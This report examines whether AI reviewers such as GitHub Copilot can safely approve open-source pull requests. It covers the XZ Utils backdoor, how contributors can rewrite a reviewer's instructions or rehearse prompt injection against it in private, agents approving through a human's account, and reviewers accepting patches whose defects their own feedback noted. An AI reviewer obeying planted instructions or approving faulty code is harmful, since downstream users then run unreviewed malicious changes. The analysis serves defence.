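# AI approval of code changes in open-source software: risks and safeguards

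## What an approval is meant to guarantee in open source

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and change. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) cites an estimate that 90% of applications contain open-source code. A project keeps its code, and the history of every change to it, in a repository, usually on a hosting platform such as GitHub. Anyone can propose a change to a public repository, but only a maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes or release the project, can add it to the project's code.

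Many projects have their platform block changes from being merged into the main code until a reviewer approves them. Since September 2026, GitHub has let an AI reviewer give that approval. An AI reviewer is a system built on a large language model that reads a proposed change and gives comments or a verdict. Whether a project can safely allow this depends on what the approval provided before.

### From a stranger's pull request to a release

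Suppose a stranger notices that a small library for handling dates crashes on 29 February. She copies the repository, corrects two lines and opens a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review. Maintainers see her description of the change next to the diff, the line-by-line difference between the current and proposed code. Her description may not match what the code does.

The platform then runs the project's automated tests. A workflow file in the repository sets which jobs run and with what access, for example whether a job can use the project's passwords. Because this file is in the repository, a pull request can propose changes to it too. The tests catch the failures that somebody thought to test for, and the project can require them to pass before a merge.

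Next a maintainer reads the diff, asks for a test that covers leap years, gets one and approves. This approval counts under a required-approvals rule, a repository setting that blocks merging until a change has a set number of approving reviews. A friendly comment is only advisory and doesn't unblock the merge. The approval should also apply to one exact version of the code, because otherwise the stranger could get harmless code approved and swap it afterwards. The highest level of the *Source* requirements in SLSA, a public specification for securing how software is written and built, prevents this by requiring approval of the final revision.

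The maintainer now merges the pull request, which makes it part of the project's main code. Some projects instead use automatic merge, where the platform merges the pull request without further human action once every required check and approval is present. Either way, an approval record remains, a signed or logged statement of who or what approved which exact version. These records contain less information than they appear to. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a study of a London fintech startup's own repository, describes a pull request of 922 changed lines that passed its required check, received an approval on the final revision and was merged less than a minute later. GitHub recorded the accounts, the revision, the check result and the times, but not who decided to approve.

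Merged code reaches the people who install a library only after a maintainer makes a release by choosing a version number, packing the files into an archive and publishing it. Package registries and Linux distributions such as Debian then pass the release on to downstream users, the people, projects and companies whose software depends on the package. An attack that reaches its victims this way is called a supply-chain compromise. Approval covers only the pull request, but a maintainer may build the archive on a private machine, and the archive may contain files that no reviewer has seen. Releases therefore need their own controls.

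### Four things an approval can provide

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, onboarding, team awareness and governance among the purposes of code review, in addition to finding bugs. Deciding who or what may approve a change requires separating four functions: fault detection, a second identity that a thief of one account does not control, a second person who understands the code, and someone answerable for the decision.

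Human reviewers miss some faults, so their approval does not prove that code is sound. For *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022), three analysts examined 3,261 candidate pull requests from 77 GitHub projects and found 187 bugs that reviewers had missed, in 173 of the pull requests. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one in Chromium OS, where review is mandatory. According to *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024), the dataset held 516 reviews that caught a defect and 374 that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch the defect in longer reviews and less likely to when the change was spread over many directories. Neither study gives a miss rate for ordinary pull requests, because both used selected cases.

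According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, reviewers who add a "Reviewed-by" line to a change state that they have carried out a technical review and know of no issue that would justify leaving it out. They also state that they do not guarantee the change will work.

Requiring a second identity also protects against stolen accounts. If no single account can get code merged, an attacker who steals one must still compromise or deceive another person, so even a mediocre reviewer adds some protection. A lone maintainer's approval of a stranger's pull request does not provide this protection. SLSA's two-party rule requires two trusted persons, meaning humans whom the project has authorised to propose and approve changes, and these can be the author and a reviewer or two reviewers. The stranger is not a trusted person, so the maintainer is the only one who has vouched for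 the change. Anyone who steals the maintainer's account can open a pull request from a throwaway account and approve it with the stolen one. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes the same attack by someone who controls two accounts, and warns that a robot account with permission to review can serve as the second.

An approval should also mean that somebody besides the author understands the code well enough to judge it now and repair it after the author has gone. It is weak evidence of that, because an approval looks the same whether the reviewer studied the diff or never read it. SLSA lists approving without proper review, or "rubber stamping", among the threats it does not address. In the public GitHub projects that Agarwal and colleagues sampled, about 14% of merged human-written pull requests had no human review.

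Manji's records show that an approval does not necessarily mean a person has read the change. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the startup's main code, excluding those by automated dependency updaters, had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only such approval came from a coding agent, an AI system that writes and handles code, acting through the technical lead's account. Some of the agents' approvals passed on the lead's decision, while in other cases the lead had left the decision to the agent, and nobody recorded which were which. This is one company with three engineers, studied by its own technical lead, so the 27% share may not hold elsewhere, but the same ambiguity would arise for any team that lets agents use people's accounts.

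Answerability means that others can ask a particular person for reasons, and that this person stands to lose something if the reasons were bad. The kernel project requires contributors to sign off under a known identity and refuses anonymous contributions. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, but still reserves human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named human must bear legal accountability. The need for answerability therefore does not depend on whether machines find more bugs than people.

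A single human approval usually attaches a name to a code change and catches some faults. In open source, it often doesn't add a second identity to the author's, and the record doesn't show whether the approver understood the change.

### What is different about open source

An open-source project receives pull requests from accounts that may be a week old and belong to anyone, whereas a company knows who its programmers are, pays its reviewers and can discipline both.

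The reviewers are often volunteers. Small teams or single individuals maintain some of the most widely used components, as Przymus and Durieux point out, and many of them keep working through burnout out of a sense of duty. *The End of Code Review* reports that contributions are delayed for weeks and that projects die because maintainers run out of review capacity while patches keep arriving. This is the best argument for an AI reviewer in open source, since without one a patch may realistically get only a quick look from a tired person, or no answer at all.

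Openness helps both defenders and attackers. SLSA notes that a large, engaged user base makes it more likely that somebody spots bad code. But an attacker can also copy the code, tests, workflow files and any public instructions for an AI reviewer. With the same model, they can recreate the review privately and try different framings until a harmful change passes. They can also rehearse prompt injection, which means planting text that the model treats as an instruction. They can't make a private copy of a human maintainer to practise on. A high refusal rate, the share of harmful pull requests that the reviewer rejects in a test, is therefore less reassuring when attackers get unlimited private attempts and need only one success.

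A mistake also spreads to the code's users. Przymus and Durieux give the example of core-js, a JavaScript library with 32 million downloads a week. The people harmed by a bad merge there had no part in choosing the review rule.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that includes liblzma, a library many Linux systems load. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009 as an unpaid hobby. In 2024, an unknown attacker nearly gained a way into a great many servers through XZ Utils by earning Collin's trust.

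*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) begins its account on 29 October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch to the project's mailing list. In April 2022, somebody using the name Jigar Kumar began to complain that Jia Tan's patches were waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. Another complainer, using the name Dennis Ens, urged Collin to hand the project on. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. By the end of June he was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer. Cox thinks the complainers were probably invented, because many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else online.

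The pressure worked, and by the end of December 2022 Jia Tan was merging directly into the repository. In March 2023 Jia Tan built a first release and changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service, so that its reports on the project went to Jia Tan. Most of the work in these years was dull and genuine. Przymus and Durieux sorted the attacker's contributions line by line and found more documentation and translation than code. Only eight commits (saved sets of changes), all from 2024, were malicious. Collin later reviewed the history commit by commit and marked one after another as "OK" in his notes on the website of his project group, Tukaani. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make this kind of credibility easier to build.

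The attack had two parts. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added some binary files to the folder of test data. Compression projects keep damaged archives there to test how the software handles them, and according to a long-standing note in the folder, many of the files had no more readable source. The new files would therefore not have looked unusual to a reviewer. A day later Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as a release archive with one altered build script. Freund (2024) established in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the altered line was never in the repository. When a Linux distribution built the package, the script extracted code from the test files and added it to liblzma. It did this only on one common type of processor and only during a Debian-style or Red Hat-style package build, probably to frustrate investigators.

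The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use liblzma, but several distributions had modified it to work with systemd, the software that starts a machine's services, and that change made it load liblzma. The backdoor in liblzma then replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check login signatures. Anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

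Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating slow logins on his Debian machines. Logins were using a lot of processor time, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, was reporting errors. He traced the delay to liblzma and published a warning on 29 March 2024, adding that he was not a security researcher. The Intercept (2024) describes him as spotting the backdoor inadvertently, and Przymus and Durieux also credit luck. By the time he found it, the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

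Answerability failed most completely, because nobody could find a real person behind Jia Tan's name, signing key and two years of good work. Collin's statement, Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both bad archives, but the signatures did not reveal who Jia Tan was.

The safeguard of having a second person understand each change also failed. Collin knew the code well, but he was short of energy and no longer looked at everything. He admits in his notes that he never reviewed the .github folder, where GitHub projects keep their workflow files. Fault detection failed because the payload was unreadable in a diff and the trigger was in an archive outside any pull request. Review also missed a visible fault, a stray full stop in a build file that disabled a security feature called Landlock. The Git version history lists Collin as the committer of that change, and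 Cox thinks he probably missed the typo.

Nobody stole an account, and no second identity was needed because Jia Tan could merge alone. If a rule had required another trusted person's approval, Collin might have seen the test files. The rule would not have protected the archive, though, and the person who invented Kumar and Ens might eventually have invented a co-reviewer too.

### Four degrees of delegation

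A project can choose how much of this work to give an AI reviewer. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) distinguishes an assessment, which appears in every review but does not count toward the merge rules, from an approval, which does count and which administrators must switch on. Including plain comments and automatic merge, there are four levels of delegation, from least to most: comments, assessment, approval that counts, and automatic merge.

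| Degree | What the AI reviewer does | What people still have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory comments | Points out possible problems in the diff | Judge the change, approve it and merge it |
| Advisory verdict | Also states whether the change is ready to approve | Judge the change, approve it and merge it |
| Counted approval | Submits an approval that satisfies the required-approvals rule | Give any further approvals the rule requires, and merge |
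| Counted approval with automatic merge | Submits a counted approval, after which the platform can merge | Give any further approvals the rule requires |

The largest step is from treating an AI reviewer's verdict as advice to counting it as an approval. If a project requires only one approval, as Manji's startup did, code can then be merged without anyone but its author having read it. The settings page does not always show how far a project relies on AI review. When the startup's technical lead left a decision to an agent, the agent approved through the lead's account. GitHub showed a human approval, but in practice the project was counting an AI reviewer's approval.

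## What changes when an AI reviewer's approval counts

GitHub's AI reviewer is part of Copilot, the company's family of AI coding tools. Before September 2026, its reviews were only advice. According to GitHub's 2025 documentation, Copilot always left a "Comment" review, which never counted toward required approvals.

### How an AI review runs

A review of the stranger's fix for the 29 February crash starts when somebody assigns Copilot to the pull request or a setting does so automatically. According to GitHub's product overview, a repository's owner can have Copilot review every pull request from people with access to Copilot. If the stranger has no such access, the maintainer can request the review. Scripts can also request one, as GitHub's *Copilot code review* notice of 2 October 2026 explains. After its first review, Copilot reviews the pull request again only on request, unless the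 project asks for a review of every new push.

Copilot next starts a temporary machine through GitHub Actions, the service that runs a project's automated jobs, and works on the code there. If that service fails, Copilot still posts a review, but a more limited one.

Copilot then gathers context beyond the diff, which would show two changed lines in the date library but not the functions that call them. Since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026), the reviewer has looked up related code, references and the directory structure as it needs them. If the contributor's description includes an issue number, Copilot can also fetch the matching record from a connected system. According to GitHub's instructions for users, Copilot does not see replies to its comments, so if the stranger replies to explain why it is wrong, only people will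 read her explanation. The instructions also warn that a repeat review may raise points that somebody has already dismissed.

Copilot does not review log files, SVG images or the files that list a project's dependencies, such as package.json and Gemfile.lock. Excluding dependency files matters for security because an attacker can bring in a malicious package by adding one line to them. In June 2026, GitHub described an option that lets administrators hide further paths from the reviewer.

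The project adds its own prompt through instruction files in the repository. The date library's maintainer might write that every change to date arithmetic needs a leap-year test. Copilot reads these files from the branch that contains the proposed changes, not from the project's main code, so that people can try new instructions before merging them. As written, Copilot's rule also lets a contributor rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request that it is reviewing.

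According to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), Copilot can also build the software, run its tests and execute short scripts of its own, behind a firewall that limits its internet access. For the date library, it could call the repaired function with 29 February to check whether the function still crashes.

After reviewing a change, Copilot posts comments, each rated high, medium or low in severity, and an overview that includes its approval assessment. These appear under a bot account named copilot-pull-request-reviewer. If administrators have enabled approvals and the assessment is favourable, Copilot can submit an "Approve" review, which counts as an approval. A human reviewer on GitHub can also block a merge by choosing "Request changes", but GitHub's documentation describes no equivalent power for Copilot. A maintainer can approve and merge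 a change over Copilot's objections.

### A hosted reviewer or an agent in a workflow

Copilot is a hosted review app. GitHub chooses the models, runs them and posts the result, while the project adjusts a few settings. A project can instead run a general coding agent from a workflow file. When a pull request arrives, a job loads the code, puts the diff and description into a prompt the project wrote, sends it to a model the project chose, and uses its access token to post the answer. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* describes how its writer, Andrea Griffiths, turned her personal review checklist into a workflow that blocks the merge if it finds critical issues.

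A workflow gives a project more control than a hosted app, but also makes the project responsible for security. The project can keep the same model and prompt for months, so its tests of them still apply. Griffiths describes a dangerous workflow that copies a stranger's text into a prompt, then runs the model's output as a command with the project's token. With a hosted app, maintainers don't have to build the workflow themselves, but they still face the underlying problem of a model reading text from strangers.

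Either arrangement leaves a clearer approval record than the one at Manji's startup, where agents used the technical lead's account.

### What GitHub changed between August and December 2026

GitHub began letting Copilot's approvals count on 1 September 2026 in a public preview, a trial whose terms may still change. The feature is off by default. An enterprise's administrators can keep it off everywhere or leave the choice to each organisation (a group of repositories under one owner). An organisation's administrators can turn it on or off for all repositories, turn it on for chosen ones, or let each repository's administrators decide. Within a repository, administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

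If somebody pushes new commits, GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval and Copilot must review again, so each approval covers only one version of the code.

Other changes came before and after, starting with GitHub's announcement of 27 August 2026, and several affect the basis for an approval. The latest are GitHub's *Copilot code review* updates of 6 and 17 November 2026.

| Announcement | What changed |
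| --- | --- |
| GitHub, 27 August | Automatic reviews extend to pull requests by bots. Pull requests by Copilot's own coding agent get a full review. The limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines goes. |
| GitHub, 1 September | Every review includes an approval assessment. Administrators can let Copilot's approvals count. |
| GitHub, 11 September | Copilot resolves its own comments once a later commit deals with them. It can run builds and tests. Reviews at the cheaper "Lite" level use several agents. |
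| GitHub, 2 October | The deeper "Balanced" level has been the default since 28 September. |
| GitHub, 6 November | Balanced reviews use three reviewer models and another that combines their findings. The overview lists files that Copilot did not review. |
| GitHub, 17 November | In preview, Copilot can choose the depth of review itself, read related public repositories and flag exposed passwords and keys. |

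Neither November update changed the approval rules, and GitHub's documentation, revised since the launch, still labels approvals a public preview. The review process, however, has kept changing. Pogorelec (2026), in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, reported on 1 December that the top level, "Max", uses eight agents and combines their findings.

GitHub reports that in its experiments using the multi-agent design for Lite reviews, the average number of comments that developers addressed rose by 47% for high-severity findings, 31% for medium and 11% for low, while the cost of a review fell by about 8%. These figures are encouraging for a tool that gives advice, but they don't measure how often Copilot approves a change it should have stopped. A project needs to know this before it counts Copilot's approval.

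Automatic resolution of review comments matters more once an AI reviewer's approval counts. A project can set GitHub to block a merge until every review comment is resolved. Copilot can now raise an objection, decide that a new commit addresses it, resolve the comment and approve the change, so a person may never look at the disputed point.

Copilot's Adaptive option lets it choose how deeply to review a pull request. Copilot estimates the request's complexity and risk, then gives routine changes a quick pass and risky ones a deeper look. A harmful change that Copilot mistakes for routine may therefore get the shallowest review.

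### Who controls the reviewer

GitHub chooses the models that Copilot uses for reviews, and a maintainer who turns on counted approvals can't switch them. GitHub may use models that an organisation has not enabled for Copilot's chat, and since November Copilot can move to another model when the preferred one is unavailable. A project that tests the reviewer therefore can't assume that the same models will review its later pull requests.

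Contributors have some control over how deeply Copilot reviews a pull request. Copilot uses the level chosen when the review was requested. If nobody chose one, it uses the level of any earlier review of the same pull request, then the requester's personal setting, and finally the repository's setting. For a new pull request, the requester is the author. Administrators can set a maximum level, which limits cost but doesn't prevent a shallow review. GitHub lets outsiders request reviews with their own Copilot plans by default, but administrators can turn this off.

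Contributors can influence the instructions too, as the rule about branches shows. Repository administrators can stop reviews from using custom instructions, but this also disables their own. They can also leave the instruction files off the list of paths that Copilot may approve, so that a person must approve any pull request that edits them. The same precaution makes sense for the dependency lists that Copilot doesn't review.

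### What happens to the four functions of an approval

Fault detection is the part of review that suffers least when Copilot replaces a human reviewer. Copilot can run the code, look up every place that calls a changed function, and review the fortieth pull request of the day as thoroughly as the first. This may well be an improvement for a volunteer project whose reviewers often only glanced at changes before approving them. But GitHub warns that Copilot will miss problems and make mistakes, and tells users to supplement its feedback with a human review. If a project requires only one approval and counts Copilot's, it no longer requires that human review.

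A second identity is still required, but it loses much of its value. Someone who steals a maintainer's password doesn't gain control of Copilot's account, but can still submit a change for Copilot to review, then revise it and ask again if Copilot objects. A human colleague might wonder why the maintainer is suddenly rewriting the login code at night, and call to ask. Copilot judges the code and its context, and has no independent knowledge of the person. Under a rule that an AI reviewer could satisfy, Jia Tan's test files in the XZ case would have gone to a bot instead of to Collin, the one person with years of knowledge of the project.

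GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, so under a required-approvals rule, a lone maintainer cannot merge their own changes without bypassing the rule. An AI approval adds a check in this case, because there is no human reviewer for it to replace.

When an AI's approval counts, the project can no longer be sure that a second person understands the code. Copilot has an optional memory that stores details about a repository, but this doesn't give the project a person who can repair the code when the author leaves. The loss also affects contributors. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, Steve Francia, who created the widely used Go libraries Cobra and Afero, describes review as an exchange in which the reviewer gets to know an unfamiliar part of the project and the contributor learns how the project writes code. Copilot can't respond to the contributor's side of that exchange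 because it doesn't see her replies.

A bot has no reputation or job to lose, so responsibility for its approval falls on whoever merges the change. If merging is automatic, responsibility falls on the administrator who enabled this setup, who may never have seen the pull request. A project that counts AI approvals should write down who answers for them, because GitHub's settings don't require it to name anyone.

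The approval record does improve in one way, because Copilot's reviews carry its own name. Since November, GitHub's API has also marked them explicitly as Copilot's. The API can also show the effort level and instructions that Copilot reported using for a comment. An auditor could separate these approvals from human ones in minutes, which was impossible at Manji's startup.

### Earlier approvals without a person

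Projects let software approve changes long before language models could review code. Dependabot, a GitHub bot, opens pull requests that update a project's dependencies to newer versions. *GitHub Copilot app for Beginners* (Harrison, 2026) describes sorting this constant stream of requests as tedious, repetitive work to hand to an AI agent. Many projects had already automated this work with a short workflow that approved and merged small updates once the tests passed.

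Such a workflow applies a fixed rule that the pull request must come from Dependabot, change the version number only slightly, and pass the tests. Nobody has examined the new code, but the approval clearly means that the request met those conditions. An attacker can't get an exception through persuasion. An AI reviewer weighs what it reads, so it can catch a fault that no fixed rule describes, but a well-chosen description might also sway it.

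Anybody who could write to a GitHub repository used to be able to add a workflow that approved their own pull request, and so merge code that no other person had seen. GitHub closed this loophole in 2022 by adding a setting that controls whether workflows may approve pull requests. New personal repositories start with that permission off. Copilot's approvals bring back a milder form of the problem, because an insider can't dictate an approval but can ask Copilot for one on a branch where the insider wrote Copilot's instructions.

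### The case for delegation

The main argument for counting AI approvals is that reviewers are scarce. Griffiths reports that Copilot has done more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold rise in less than a year, and that more than one in five code reviews on GitHub now involve an agent. She adds that one developer can start a dozen agent sessions before lunch, but people's capacity to review has not kept up.

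When Francia wrote his essay, he had not meaningfully reviewed a pull request in months on Cobra or Afero, two widely used projects he maintains. Cobra interprets the commands that people type into kubectl, the standard tool for controlling Kubernetes clusters, and into GitHub's command-line program. Cobra had 243 open issues and 118 open pull requests, and Afero had 114 issues and 55 pull requests. A report of a security vulnerability in Afero had been open since June 2025, and Francia noticed it only while writing the essay.

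Money for more reviewers is scarce and unevenly spread. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an analysis for the Association for Computing Machinery, a computing society. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsorship, took in about $2.4 million. Francia was in the first group of maintainers to receive support from the Secure Open Source Fund. By his count, the fund covers about 200 projects, while GitHub hosts over 420 million repositories.

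An AI review is cheap by comparison. GitHub estimates that a Balanced review uses $0.25 to $5 of credits, not counting machine time. At those prices, reviewing each of Cobra's 118 waiting pull requests once would cost about $30 to $590.

Francia's best point is that on most projects the choice is often between an AI review and no review. He recounts a discussion among developers of the Go programming language about contributions written with AI, in which Rob Pike advised refusing them and Russ Cox wanted to apply the usual standard of review. Francia thinks both positions are reasonable for Go, which has full-time contributors paid by Google, but that both assume somebody is available to review. Where nobody is, he suggests, an answer from an AI within a day may be more respectful than never getting one from a person.

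His own trial also shows how AI can add to the backlog. He let Jules, Google's coding agent, work on two smaller projects while he went on a cruise. Jules kept reopening proposals he had not yet merged, and he came home to more than 120 pull requests containing roughly five distinct sets of changes. The problems Jules had found were real, but every fix needed correction, and he had to check each duplicate before closing it. The authors Zorz reports on accept that AI-written contributions may improve as models do, but note that a person still has to assess the extra volume.

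### The case against, and what a counted approval adds

In *Code review in the age of AI* (2025), GitHub itself took the opposing view, arguing that developers would always decide whether to merge code. It said AI could handle mechanical checks, such as spotting typos and familiar security mistakes, but people had to decide on design trade-offs, teach newer colleagues and judge whether a feature should exist at all. It described the pull request as a social contract under which nothing shipped until a person was willing to take responsibility for it.

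Part of that argument is out of date, because GitHub based it on models that did mostly pattern matching, and its reviewer now runs tests and follows a change through the whole repository. The rest of the argument does not depend on how capable the models are. Francia found that neither Jules nor Copilot could determine whether a pull request belonged in Afero, because the answer depended on plans and past debates that nobody had written down. Better documentation might supply some of that context, but it would not make a model the owner of the decision.

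GitHub has not formally reversed its position, since counting Copilot's approvals is optional and a person still has to merge the change unless automatic merge is on. But that person may rely on Copilot's approval without reading the change, and with automatic merge there may be no person at that step. Griffiths advises letting Copilot review first and treating its review as "a prerequisite, not a replacement", but GitHub's approval setting allows it to replace human review.

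The shortage of reviewers justifies using AI reviews more than it justifies counting them as approvals. An AI reviewer already finds faults and gives contributors a quick answer through its comments and advisory assessment. A maintainer who then reads the change can approve it with one more click, so counting Copilot's approval saves almost no time. It saves real time only when nobody else reads the change, and it is useful to a lone maintainer whose own pull requests nobody else can approve. Francia must therefore decide which of the 118 pull requests in his backlog he would be willing to merge into Cobra without reading them.

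## Measuring how well the reviewer judges ordinary changes

Copilot gives an approval assessment in every review, whether or not its approvals count. Francia could therefore leave its approvals uncounted for a few months, collect the assessments and see which of Cobra's pull requests Copilot would have approved. Engineers call this running a system in shadow mode. Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, tested a model that predicts which code changes will cause incidents. According to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), the model had done well on past changes, and the next step was to run it in shadow mode during live events.

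### Running a trial in which the verdicts don't count

The maintainers should first write down which model, prompt and effort setting they will test, and how many bad approvals they would tolerate, because they could easily loosen that limit after seeing the results.

Each pull request then needs two verdicts on the same version of the code, one from the AI reviewer and one from a person. If the person asks for a correction and approves the second version, comparing that approval with the AI's objection to the first version would show a false disagreement. The person should also decide before seeing the AI's verdict. Copilot posts its reviews on the pull request, so the cleanest way to keep the verdicts independent is to replay each pull request in a private copy of the repository, without the human comments. A project that runs its own agent from a workflow can send the verdicts to a private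 log instead.

The most informative cases are changes that the AI would have approved and a person rejected. Maintainers should read all of these, along with a random sample of the cases where the two agreed. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) explain in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* that rechecking only the disagreements overstates a reviewer's accuracy, because every correction then raises its measured accuracy.

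Human verdicts are an imperfect standard for comparison, and human review may be becoming less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked the number of human reviewer comments per thousand lines in open-source repositories for AI research and development. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level on pull requests that used AI, and to 46% on the others.

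A project can also check the concerns that human reviewers raise. For *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of reviews of the files that instruct coding agents, two people checked each human concern by looking at whether the author later changed the text in question, whether the author conceded the point or correctly rebutted it, and whether the claim was true. This left 1,962 concerns from 468 pull requests. Two judges then credited an AI review with a concern only if they could quote the passage in the review that raised it.

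The last comparison is with defects that appear after merging. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) recommends linking reviews to later commits, test results and reverts (merges that a project undoes). A common method, the SZZ algorithm, takes the lines that a bug fix changed and searches the history for the commit that introduced them. This comparison takes months, and it treats a change as sound until someone finds a defect in it. The XZ test files would have counted as sound for the five weeks before Freund's warning.

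### Recall, false alarms and precision

Three numbers summarise the results. Recall is the share of bad changes that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of good changes that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are bad. The refusal rate in a test with harmful pull requests is the reviewer's recall on those pull requests.

Suppose a project receives 10,000 pull requests, of which 10 are malicious, and its reviewer has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The reviewer catches 9 of the 10 malicious changes and also flags about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones.

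| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
| Approved | 1 | about 9,490 | about 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 509 changes the reviewer flags are malicious, a precision of under 2%, although its detection rate and false-positive rate both look respectable. Precision is this low because malicious changes are so rare that even a small percentage of the harmless ones far outnumbers them.

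The reviewer is right about 95% of the time, but average accuracy is a poor guide here because a reviewer that approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time and catch no attacks. The two kinds of error also have very different consequences. At ten minutes each, the 500 false alarms would take a maintainer about 83 hours, after which the harmless changes could still go in. If the project requires only the AI's approval, the one malicious change could reach downstream users without anyone else reading it.

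Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce the flagged changes to about 109 and raise precision to 8%, but the malicious change would still get through. Precision matters most for advisory comments, because people stop reading comments from a tool that raises too many false alarms. Once the reviewer's approvals count toward merging a change, the most important measure is how many bad changes it approves.

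Ordinary bugs are much more common than attacks. At Prime Video, about 5% of commits had historically caused incidents. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) shows how the share of defective code affects the reliability of rejections, using six AI reviewers and short, self-contained functions. With the same reviewers, 34.7% of rejections would be of correct code if 10% of the code were defective, but only 12.1% if 30% were. Under another set of labels for which functions were correct, these figures were 59.2% and 27.3%, so a project also needs to decide what counts as a defect.

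Small projects will struggle to measure recall. If 20 pull requests in a trial are faulty and the reviewer flags 16, its recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%.

### Benchmarks of AI review

Published benchmarks have larger samples, but most score comments rather than verdicts. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, half of which had needed changes after human review. The best combination of tool and model found 23% of the problems that people had raised, and 17% of its comments matched one. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates and is high only if both are, was 19.4%. The models date from 2025, so today's should do better. The scoring was also harsh, because any comment on a clean pull request counted as a false alarm, even if it identified a real problem that the human reviewers had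 missed.

In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built MCR-Bench from 2,269 reviews with at least two rounds of comments and corrections. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached an F1 score of 0.55, with 58% precision and 63% recall. The rise from 19% doesn't show progress, because the tasks differ and the models in MCR-Bench could read the earlier discussion, where people had already raised some of the defects. The models did worse in later rounds, which is a concern for any project that lets Copilot judge whether a new commit has dealt with an old objection.

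Neither benchmark is a good test of whether a reviewer catches security problems. In MCR-Bench, security and privacy problems make up 0.63% of the labelled defects, or roughly 34 cases, so a reviewer could miss all of them with almost no effect on its score.

In a test closer to an approval, Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, pass or fail the same 90 AI-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. Each model reviewed the patches at low, medium and high effort, and could read the code and run tests but had no internet access. All 90 patches had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but stronger tests and a later check of every label found that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct.

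| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Mean cost per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 60% | 9% | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 64% | 20% | $0.004 |
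| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. Shen and colleagues calculate that, in a project where one incoming patch in six is wrong, the share of merged patches that are correct would rise from 83% with no reviewer to 91% with Opus at medium effort.

These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. The patches were chosen to be hard cases, as they had already passed one set of tests. A single AI judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stronger test may require something that wasn't requested in the bug report, but nobody checked its judgements. Without those 32, there are too few patches to show reliably that more effort helps. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI reviews to control which code is accepted.

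In 111 of the 290 cases where a model accepted a wrong patch, its written feedback identified the defect. Perhaps the model treated the defective behaviour as outside the request. A project that counts approvals should therefore also test a stricter rule, under which any serious comment sends the change to a person, whatever the verdict.

Old public code is also less suitable for testing because a model may have memorized it. Opus could reproduce many of Django's official fixes from the bug report alone. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for bugs whose fix it had completely memorized, compared with 27% for bugs whose fix it had partly memorized. The completely memorized bugs may just have been harder to review, but the gap is a good reason to include recent pull requests in any trial.

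### What developers do with AI comments

Field studies avoid artificial test sets by looking at how developers respond to the reviewer's comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, in 239 GitHub repositories. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. They dismissed 35.8% of the comments about functional faults as invalid.

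*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favorable result from 54,713 comments in 341 Python repositories. Developers had resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comment threads, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of OpenAI Codex's.

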